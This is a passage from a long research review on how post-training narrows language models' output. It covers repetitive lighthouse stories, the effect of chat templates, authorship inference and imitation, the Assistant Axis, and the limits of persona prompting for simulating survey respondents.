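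Another model extracted the characters' names, occupations and settings, and a statistical procedure picked out the most common ones. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 per cent, "keeper" in 48.1 per cent and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent. The other eight were two names, Mara and Elara, and six occupations, including clockmaker, baker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

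The models differed more than the pooled figure suggests. The name Elias came mostly from Gemini, while GPT tended to use Mara and Olmo tended to use Elara. Claude used the word "lighthouse" most often but almost never used the name Elias. Combining the output of all four models would give a wider range of names than using one model, but many of the characters would still work in a lighthouse.

People rarely write about any of this. In a collection of 272,600 human stories from the same Reddit forum, only 235 mention a lighthouse, or 0.09 per cent. The writers were responding to specific story ideas, so the collection isn't an exact comparison for the request "Write a story". But the gap is so wide that a better-matched collection is unlikely to close it. The words are also rare in published novels and in the web fiction on which Olmo 3 trained.

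Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's post-training data with a classifier that separates fiction from other text. They counted the stories that contained at least one of the 11 words:

| Stage of training | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The proportion rises with each stage but stays far below that in the models' output. The name Elara appears about 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and about 6,600 times per million in Olmo's own, some sixty times as often. Copying the overall proportions in the data therefore can't explain the result. Typicality bias is also a poor explanation, because it sharpens preferences that the base model already has, and the base model presumably uses these words as rarely as the web fiction does. Nobody has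 checked this by giving the base model the same five requests.

Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some of it is sexual or crude. Hamilton and Mimno tentatively suggest that training may discourage such material, leaving harmless stories, such as those about lighthouses, among the few kinds left. They did not test this, and it does not explain why the stories would be about lighthouses rather than bakeries or farms.

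A simpler possibility is that the overall proportion is the wrong figure to compare, because the output came from prompts that specified nothing. Users who want fan fiction usually name the characters, so a model can learn to leave those characters out unless a prompt mentions them. If most of the few training prompts that say only "write a story" are paired with lighthouse stories, ordinary next-token training would teach the model to answer such prompts that way, even though lighthouse stories are rare in the data as a whole. Sorting the training stories by how much their prompts specified would test this explanation.

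The trace also leaves the role of DPO unclear, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses are equally common in the rejected answers, it is unclear why DPO would make them more frequent. They sampled only the finished Think model, not the earlier checkpoints, so their results can't show at which stage the lighthouse became dominant. Because they traced only Olmo's data, the claim that similar preference data shaped the three commercial models remains a guess.

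### Does the chat format narrow the output by itself?

A tuned model normally receives a request inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Either could reduce variety when the model is used, regardless of how training affected its knowledge of other ways to write.

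The Olmo 3 study tested the effect of the reasoning format by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the Think models answered immediately. Variety increased in the summaries, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it did not recover on any task. Semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for summaries of news articles. The summaries also became worse. The rate at which the judge preferred Think's news summaries to the human-written references fell from 98 to 50 per cent, so some of the new variety probably came from poor summaries.

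For stories and contested topics, the paper's conclusion mostly holds. Switching reasoning off raised diversity from 0.20 to 0.25 for stories, where the base model scored 0.54, and from 0.09 to 0.10 for contested topics, where the base model scored 0.41. The models weren't trained to answer without reasoning, so the test can't show how a model trained without any reasoning would behave. But it does show that users can't recover most of the lost variety in stories by switching reasoning off.

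The chat template has a larger effect. Yun and colleagues compared the full template with the bare instruction in five tuned models, without changing the models' weights, on nine tasks at a temperature of 1. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories. On one set of story prompts, using the bare instruction raised the semantic diversity of Llama-3-8B's answers from 0.33 to 0.42. In a test that asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the full template produced almost only science news, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

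The special markers are only part of the cause. Answers were still narrow with meaningless substitutes for the markers and, to a lesser degree, with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". This fits janus's observation that text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers evenly in a Python session but not in a chat. A layout that looks like a conversation seems to be enough to bring out the assistant's habits. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports another dependence on surface form. A ban on commas made tuned models leave out much of their content but had no consistent effect on base models.

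Reasoning can't explain the template's effect, since most of these models don't reason before answering. Yun and colleagues also found the same gap in several sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched off.

They then fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without a template to see whether a model could learn to follow instructions without acquiring the narrow chat behaviour. The results depended on the story task:

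| Format in fine-tuning and in use | Writing prompts | Five-sentence stories |
|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Template in fine-tuning only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| No template in either | 0.53 | 0.40 |

On the writing prompts, the model trained and prompted without a template was almost as varied as the one trained with a template but prompted without it. On the five-sentence stories, the model that never had a template gained much less variety. Some of the variety from dropping a template therefore seems to come from the mismatch with training, which makes the model behave less like an assistant in general. The mismatch also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 39 to 24 per cent. The model that never had a template reached 44 per cent, so the template wasn't necessary for good answers.

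Yun and colleagues did not measure the variety of untuned base models, so their results can't show how much of the total loss the template causes. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same plain story opening, and also gave the tuned models a chat version. In all five models they compared, the tuned version wrote less varied stories than the base model even with the plain opening, and in nearly every case the template reduced variety further. Part of the narrowing therefore depends on the chat format, and a user with access to the raw prompt can avoid it. The rest is in the model's weights, so removing the template doesn't undo it.

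## Does a tuned model still know who is writing?

Generalizing over authorship involves at least three abilities: inferring who wrote a text, representing that person in the model's internal state, and writing as that person from only a sample of their prose. Hamilton's claim that gpt-3.5-turbo could no longer "generalize over authorship" treats these as a single ability, but tuning could damage one and spare the others. For example, a model given half a crime story might name the author if asked but still finish the story in a chatbot's style.

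### Naming the author of an unsigned text

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), Huang, Chen and Shu gave GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, blog posts and emails with lists of 10 or 20 possible authors. The model picked the right author more often than older language models and word-frequency statistics did. All the methods generally did worse with the longer list.

By late 2026, the strongest models could often name a writer without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five tuned models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have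 memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 per cent. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31 per cent of 1,258 new Reddit comments.

A model can sometimes guess an author from the subject alone. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem addressed in each of 34 recent papers on language technology. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 per cent of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53 per cent when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it was right for 76 per cent. Some of the extra accuracy comes from citations and technical details in the full text rather than from style.

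Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with none. Desai and colleagues also had the models rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76 per cent of the conference reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0.

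To simulate ordinary people, a model has to infer traits such as age, mood and first language. It might be able to do this even for a schoolchild who has never published anything, whom no model could name. The models' explanations contain hints of such inferences. In one correct answer about a journal review, Fable 5.2 cited British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax". These explanations are weaker evidence than the accuracies, because they may not match the process that produced the answers.

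These results rule out the idea that post-training generally destroys author inference. Training models to reason before they answer may even improve it. With more reasoning, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8 to 38 per cent on Reddit users it had little knowledge of. But neither study gave the same texts to a base model and its tuned version, so tuning may still have weakened the ability. Andreas's examples show only that next-token training can produce such inferences without tuning.

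### The Assistant Axis

A model's answers to questions about an author don't show what happens inside the model while it writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token to predict the next one.

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, bard and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another language model rated how fully each answer expressed the role. They discarded the answers that failed and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. They also recorded answers that each model gave in its default persona.

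They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end of this direction but much nearer the middle of the other leading ones, so the main direction roughly measured how much each character resembled the assistant.

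Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, $\bar h_r$ is the average when it fully plays role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. A model's position along $v$ indicates how close it is to its default character.

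To check that this direction affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the activations along it while the models wrote. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a shift away from the assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often, while Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman ones. With a stronger shift, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. The tuned models could therefore still produce other characters, but shifting them away from the assistant did not reliably produce a believable person.

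Lu and colleagues also made a rare comparison between a base model and its tuned version. They fed the tuned Gemma's answers into the base Gemma, repeated the analysis, and found nearly identical main directions. They conclude that these distinctions probably come from pretraining. When they shifted two base models towards the assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. The assistant seems to be built partly from helpful human characters that the base model already learned.

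The Gemma comparison is good evidence that tuning preserved a broad map of character types. But both versions were reading the same answers, so it doesn't show that they would choose the same characters when writing. The roles are also stock types, each named in an instruction, whereas a latent author is more specific and has to be inferred from the text. Lu and colleagues discarded answers that failed to express the role, so the map can't show how often role-play fails.

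Context does affect a tuned model's character, at least in how much it resembles the assistant, although Kang and colleagues consider the model's personality largely independent of context. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked each model's position on the axis. Practical questions and coding tasks kept the models near the assistant. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. Lu and colleagues describe tuned models as only "loosely" tethered to their default.

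Moving away from the assistant character doesn't necessarily make a model's writing more varied, since the model could still write the same ghost story every time. Kang and colleagues cite the axis as the place where diversity collapses, but Lu and colleagues studied which character a model adopts, not how much its outputs differ.

Developers may also keep models closer to the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues prevented activations from moving too far from it, which cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This would make an assistant safer, but it could also keep the model from playing people who are unlike an assistant.

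### Writing like someone from a few samples

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuned models can imitate the writing of ordinary people. They collected news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blog posts by 400 authors. In each test, a model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the author's style. As a baseline, some models wrote from the summary alone.

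To score the results, the researchers trained classifiers on the authors' real writing. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier's top five guesses included the true author, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the imitator. Random guessing would score 10 per cent for news, about 3 for emails and 5 for Reddit and blogs.

| Text | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the author | 95 | 80 | 90 | 96 |
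| Imitation from five samples | 92 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| Written from the summary alone | 88 | 29 | 19 | 20 |

The samples clearly helped with emails, Reddit posts and blogs, so the model did pick up and use something about the author. The high score for news is less impressive because each journalist covers particular subjects, and the summary alone gave the classifier most of what it needed to identify the author. Imitations of informal writing were much harder to attribute than the real texts.

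Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle with personal style, but one of their measures gives a more favourable result. They profiled each author using countable features, such as types of words and patterns of syntax, and matched each text to the closest profile. In a follow-up with three models, imitated blog posts matched the right author 83 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for real posts in the main test. For Reddit, the figures were 72 per cent for imitations and 74 per cent for real posts. The models may therefore reproduce an author's countable habits while missing other patterns that the trained classifiers detect.

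The imitations also retained signs of machine writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified at least 99 per cent of the real texts as human, but only 19 per cent of Gemini's imitated blog posts and fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues warn that the detector may be better at recognising text from OpenAI's models, which would make the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o misleading.

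Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed little. Giving the models up to the first 50 words of the real text made GPTZero more likely to classify their continuations as human. The share of Reddit continuations that passed as human rose from 11 to 22 per cent, but attribution to the author barely improved.

All six models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. Desai and colleagues ran a smaller test with the newer Opus 5.5. They asked it to imitate 565 Reddit users from memory, given only a username and a forum. It wrote two comments for each user, and the researchers asked the same model who had written them. It recognized its imitations of 74 (45 per cent) of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, and none of the 149 whom it neither knew nor had identified.

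This suggests that a tuned model can turn some of its knowledge of a writer into prose. It also suggests that the model is worse at imitating writers than at recognizing them, since it had identified all 166 users from their real writing. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose these users partly for the model's earlier success in identifying them, and it might have failed on other real comments by the same people. Using Opus 5.5 as the judge is also a problem, because it might recognize the user from a favourite topic or catchphrase even if a human reader would find the comment unconvincing.

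Neither imitation study included a base model. Tuning might explain the poor imitations of informal writing, but five short samples may be too few for any current model to imitate a writer well.

### What happens when a model edits someone's writing

A model that edits a text works from the author's own words, so it could in principle keep all the signs of who wrote it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how many of those signs survive in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026, but the rewriting was done by much older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro.

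The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They asked each model to rephrase the texts or otherwise improve them, such as by correcting the grammar. They then gave every text a complexity score that combined five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, and compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

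In the paper's headline result, rewriting cut this variance by 21 to 50 per cent, with the largest cut when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. The detailed results for the two main prompts are less uniform, and include a statistically significant cut of only 18 per cent, another cut that was not significant, and a 23 per cent rise. The measure is also narrow, because two equally complex texts can sound nothing alike.

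In the study that Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes, the average complexity of stories, local news and abstracts published online rose after ChatGPT's release, while the differences between texts shrank. The press summary instead reports that growing use of language models reduced the complexity of language over time. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before the release, so language models can't explain the whole trend.

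Sourati and colleagues next tested whether rewriting hides an author's personal traits. The texts included student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress, and the writers' traits were known from questionnaires or public records. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The F1 scores below combine how many of a group's members a classifier finds with how often it is right when it places someone in that group. The last column gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over chance that disappeared after rewriting.

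| Trait | Chance | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the classifiers' ability to predict age, but more than half of their advantage for party, personality and gender survived. Their errors also skewed toward labeling writers as older, male or Democratic, whoever had written the originals.

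These figures probably overstate how much information rewriting destroyed, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts. If rewriting made everyone sound somewhat more like a Democrat but left the difference between the parties intact, the old classifier would mislabel many Republicans, while one trained on rewritten texts could still tell the parties apart. Sourati and colleagues therefore show that existing tools become less reliable, which matters to psychologists who use them, but they don't show that rewriting removes the traces of the author.

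Their analysis of individual word types has a similar weakness. They count some links between words and traits as lost because the correlation was no longer statistically significant, but the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words was as strong as before.

Desai and colleagues tried a harsher form of rewriting, asking a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to hide each author's style while keeping the content. For a set of private peer reviews, this reduced the share of authors that Opus 5.5 and Argon could identify from about 41 to 15 per cent. But Opus 5.5 still named the author of about 27 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, compared with 32 before, so people's choice of subject can identify them even after their wording has changed.

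Editing is a poor test of whether a model can simulate an author. Correcting a schoolchild's grammar removes some of the evidence that a schoolchild wrote the text, but a model that does this when asked may still be able to write new homework with the same mistakes. Sourati and colleagues measure a real loss of variety in human writing when people use an assistant to polish it, but this is different from mode collapse in simulated writers.

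### Has tuning erased authorship?

The evidence contradicts the broad claim that tuned models can no longer tell who is writing. They can identify many authors, and the one comparison of internal representations found little change in how a model distinguishes broad types of character. Writing as a particular person is the weakest of the three abilities, and the only one for which matched comparisons point to a loss. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that preference tuning made stories less like human ones, even when each story began with a real writer's words. Kang and colleagues report that base models predict a real speaker's next message better than their tuned versions do. Both results could reflect a general loss of ordinary human phrasing, with no additional loss of the individual's voice.

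A more direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the opening pages of texts by several hundred ordinary writers, have both continue the texts, and apply Wang and colleagues' classifiers to the results. The same two models could also be tested on whether they infer who is writing. Because base models often answer questions badly, researchers would instead compare the probability each model gives to the author's real next page with the probability it gives to a page on the same subject by someone else. If the tuned model favored the real page as strongly as the base model did, but its continuations were harder to attribute, it would still be detecting who was writing but not using that information in its continuations.

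## Does asking for a persona bring the variety back?

If a tuned model has lost variety only in its default output, naming different writers in the prompt should bring it back. In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person, tells a tuned model to answer as that person, and repeats this with enough descriptions to represent a population.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three short persona prompts in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* To get a Democrat's answer, they told the model to pretend to be a Democrat, put a biographical statement before the question, or showed it an earlier survey question with "Democrat" as the answer.

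Asking for a persona can restore variety between personas, so that a Democrat and a Republican give different answers. It may not restore variety within a persona, which would require two runs of "a Democrat" to differ about as often as two real Democrats do. A model can also score well on accuracy against real people while losing most of the variety.

### Matching the averages but not the people

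Suppose a survey asks 100 people under 30 and 100 people over 60 how much they trust their local newspaper, from 1 to 5. Twenty of the younger people choose each number, so their average is 3. Of the older people, 10 choose 2, 20 choose 3, 30 choose 4 and 40 choose 5, so their average is 4. One model answers 3 whenever it plays a younger person and 4 whenever it plays an older one. Another picks each answer at random, with the same probabilities as the real people in that age group.

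| | Group averages | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Variance explained by age | Squared error per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 14% | – |
| One answer per group | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Random answers in the real proportions | 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 14% | 3.0 |

The total variance of the answers $Y$ is the average variance within the groups $g$ plus the variance of the group averages:

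$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid g)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g])$$

For the real respondents, the total variance is 1.5 within age groups plus 0.25 between them, or 1.75. The model that gives one answer per group loses 86 per cent of that total, but comparing the group averages would not reveal the loss. A researcher who analysed the model's answers would conclude that age alone determines trust in newspapers.

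Scoring models on their accuracy for individual respondents favours the collapsed model over the faithful one. When only someone's age is known, the average is the safest guess, so the collapsed model has half the squared error. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that variance naturally shrinks when a model of limited capacity is optimised for accurate predictions. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and variety in real data from several countries. Of four language models, Claude had the lowest error per respondent, but others sometimes came closer to the human spread of answers.

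Low accuracy can also be misleading. *SocioBench*, a benchmark with over 480,000 survey respondents from more than 30 countries, reports that models predict individual answers correctly only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. In the newspaper example, someone who knew only the respondents' ages could get at most 30 per cent right, and only by giving the same answer for every older person. The faithful model would get 25 per cent right.

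A longer description has the same problem as an age group, though to a lesser degree. "A 34-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Democratic" fits many people, and they don't all trust their newspaper equally, so a faithful model would answer as a different nurse on each run. Two answers drawn at random from the older group's match 30 per cent of the time, and two runs of the older persona should match equally often, but the collapsed model's runs always match.

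### Evidence from surveys

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models, which they classed as four base and five tuned, with US survey respondents on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. A model scored 1 if its probabilities for the answers matched the shares of respondents who chose them, and lower the further those probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match. Without a persona, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. Personas brought most models' answers modestly closer to those of 60 demographic groups.

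The base models generally matched the public better than the tuned ones did, but this doesn't show that they had learned more about public opinion. For political moderates, davinci scored 0.79 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.71, while ada, a much smaller base model, scored 0.82. If the human shares for four ordered answers were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, an even split would score 0.83 on this measure, and always giving the most popular answer would score 0.67. A model can therefore score well by spreading its answers widely, even if it has no information about the respondents.

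In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic survey data had the same problem as the newspaper example. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, the data could match aggregate statistics but missed individual variation and the relationships between variables that a regression would estimate.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) also studied free-text answers in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 US demographic groups and asked them about topics such as immigration and life as a member of their group. They told four tuned models to speak from the perspective of each group, and collected 100 answers per group to each question. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than the people. When sorted onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. People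 placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may have affected this count. However, measures taken directly from the text also showed less variety in the models' answers.

Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't make its answers as varied as human ones overall. At 1.4 the answers became incoherent, and even then they matched human variety only on the measure based on wording.

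Post-training is a more plausible cause of the flattening than cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues blame. They argue that cross-entropy rewards the more likely text, but it also penalizes flattening. They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that flattening occurs even without alignment training, but it was not a base model. Its developer had fine-tuned it on example answers after removing the moralizing ones.

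The compression extends beyond opinions. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models' data on health, income, marriage and the order of events in people's lives with data from four surveys that follow people over time and three one-time surveys. When the prompts contained few details, the models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simplified types.

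*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models greatly understated how much well-being varies but largely preserved which social groups vary more than others. Dividing by a model's overall spread makes this pattern easier to see, but it can't recover the real amount of variation.

Not every tuned model collapses when given a persona. Skobelev and colleagues also used personas in their survey prompts, and one of their four models came close to the human level of variety. The other three models collapsed most on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys to cover many countries.

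### Portraits by outsiders

Persona prompts can create differences between groups that real members of those groups wouldn't recognize. Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves. With six measures of similarity and four models, they made 24 comparisons per group. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, models playing a white person gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The figure was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

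Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely state their own identity when they write online. A text that mentions "a person with impaired vision" is often about such people rather than by one, so the label in the prompt makes an outsider a more likely latent author. A name may work better, because people's names often appear next to what they have written. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with typical names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of real Black men and women. Names helped less for white personas.

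Researchers sometimes need only a wide range of answers, for example to find unusual problems with a product, and demographic labels weren't necessary for this. With three of the four models, random personal details, such as a cat named George and a favorite meal, produced the widest coverage. On one measure, some of the extra range came from the model repeating those details in its answers. Some of the variety between demographic personas is caricature. Asked to comment on a friend's post as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!"

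### Do richer descriptions help?

A label such as "Black woman" or "Democrat" may give the model too little to work with. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that results have been limited so far but consider prompts with much more context a promising improvement. In the most encouraging result, from a study cited in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, models replicated participants' answers about as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. Since people change their answers, their own consistency is a fairer standard than perfect prediction. But this result concerns accuracy, which alone doesn't guarantee a human level of variety, as the newspaper example shows.

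Adding detail to a persona helps with some questions more than others. According to the literature review in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Brand and colleagues could match people's brand preferences only by including individual attributes in the prompt. General perceptions of brands hardly varied with demographics in either the models' answers or people's.

Other evidence suggests that adding traits to a persona doesn't always help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), simple personas predicted responses to advertisements, marketing emails and social media posts better than richer, expert-defined ones. The paper attributes this to interference between attributes and reports that prompt length alone can't explain it.

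Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested detailed personas on a larger scale, using 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and appearance. Eight tuned models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as these personas, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people. A real person counted as matched if at least one persona's answers were as close to theirs as those of their near neighbours among the other real people. The share of people matched ranged from 6 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to raise this share.

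The models that followed their persona descriptions most closely produced the most polarized populations. Each description assigned a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. Qwen3-32B's answers matched these levels well, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but its personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 within-group standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of real people.

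That comparison overstates the polarization, because the real groups were not chosen for high or low scores on the trait. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations on the same measure. Qwen3-32B's figure is still more than three times as large, so its "high" personas were far too similar to one another. Giving each trait only three levels probably encouraged this clustering.

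The same detailed personas could also have almost no effect. On 131 moral scenarios, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. This task had no human comparison, so it is unclear how much ideology should explain, but the result shows that a trait in the prompt doesn't necessarily influence the answers.

Interviews may succeed where lists of traits fail because they record what a real person said, in that person's own words, including combinations of views a researcher wouldn't think to invent. Some researchers give base models long life stories for similar reasons.

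### Can a persona change how a model writes?

Survey answers reveal little about voice. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used personas to vary writing style. It combined 100 characters with 12 traits, such as "teenager" or a native language, and had two tuned models rewrite test questions as each of the 1,200 personas. The language of the rewritten questions varied more than that of the originals, and adding the demographic traits increased variety more than adding characters did. But the originals were mostly in standard, formal English, so their variety was easy to exceed. Truong and colleagues don't claim that the rewrites match how such people write.

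In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the models also wrote three self-introductions as each persona. Differences between personas accounted for only 17 to 51 per cent of the variation in the linguistic features measured, depending on the model. The rest was variation among the three texts written as the same persona. This suggests that the persona often had less influence on style than chance did, though the study had no human self-introductions to show how much of the variation should come from differences between writers.

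*AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* tested the realism of social media posts, rather than their variety, by comparing posts from nine open-weight models with real posts on three platforms. The models' posts remained distinguishable from human ones even after several kinds of adjustment to the models and selection among their outputs.

Rhyme is the clearest case of a habit that survives instructions. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, collected 15,018 poems from nine models using 22 prompts, which asked for rhymed verse, unrhymed verse or simply a poem. A program counted a poem as rhyming if at least four lines in ten rhymed. Without instructions about form, the models rhymed 95 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for postwar human poets. When asked for unrhymed verse, they still rhymed 53 per cent of the time, with rates of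 88 per cent for Gemini Pro and 25 per cent for Llama 3.1.

The 53 per cent figure slightly overstates how often models ignored a plain instruction not to rhyme, because some of the prompts only implied one. These included requests for a poem in the style of Walt Whitman and for blank verse, a form that Heuser thinks most of the models didn't recognize. Rhyming poems weren't clearly over-represented in the training data that Heuser could check, so imitation of that data doesn't easily explain why the models kept rhyming.

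Role-play can also produce more variety than exists in reality. Heuser asked 12 models to imagine being an editor at Random House and list the authors they had published in a given year, with each author's race. About half of the listed authors were white, compared with 90 to 95 per cent in reality.

Heuser also tested giving the models a sample of a style instead of a description. The models completed historical poems from their first five lines, and Heuser excluded completions that a model seemed to have memorized. After openings by postwar poets, the tuned Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when it was told not to rhyme. For this model, a sample of unrhymed verse therefore suppressed rhyme less than an instruction did. The Llama 3.1 base model, given the same openings, rhymed only about 10 per cent of the time.

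## Do base models simulate varied writers better?

Heuser compared one base model with its tuned version on one habit. Kang and colleagues claim much more broadly that anyone who simulates people should start from a base model. Survey simulation began with one. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) created a simulated respondent for each participant in an earlier survey of Americans by giving GPT-3 that person's background and then the same task. In one study, people had listed four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans, and GPT-3's lists resembled theirs in tone and content. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, describe the GPT-3 version in that study as an early base model.

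Argyle and colleagues looked for what they called "algorithmic fidelity", which a model has if ideas, attitudes and social background are related in its answers as they are in real groups. Hundreds of projects have since simulated respondents, mostly with tuned models, and some reported poor results. Kang and colleagues think the researchers who reported poor results blamed language models in general for faults that post-training had introduced.

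### The Berkeley comparison

To test this, Kang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, so that both models in each pair had the same pretraining. They report full results for six pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They used five collections of written conversation. One contains Reddit threads, and two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) contain people's chats with AI assistants. In the other two, people talk to each other to complete a task, such as finding a restaurant in Cambridge (MultiWOZ) or planning a day out (DialOp).

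The researchers cut each conversation just before a message from a real person and had every model write that message eight times. The 4,185 cut-off points gave 33,480 messages per model. A base model received only the conversation as plain text, ending in the person's label, so the natural continuation was that person's next message. A tuned model received the same conversation with a short instruction to continue it as the user.

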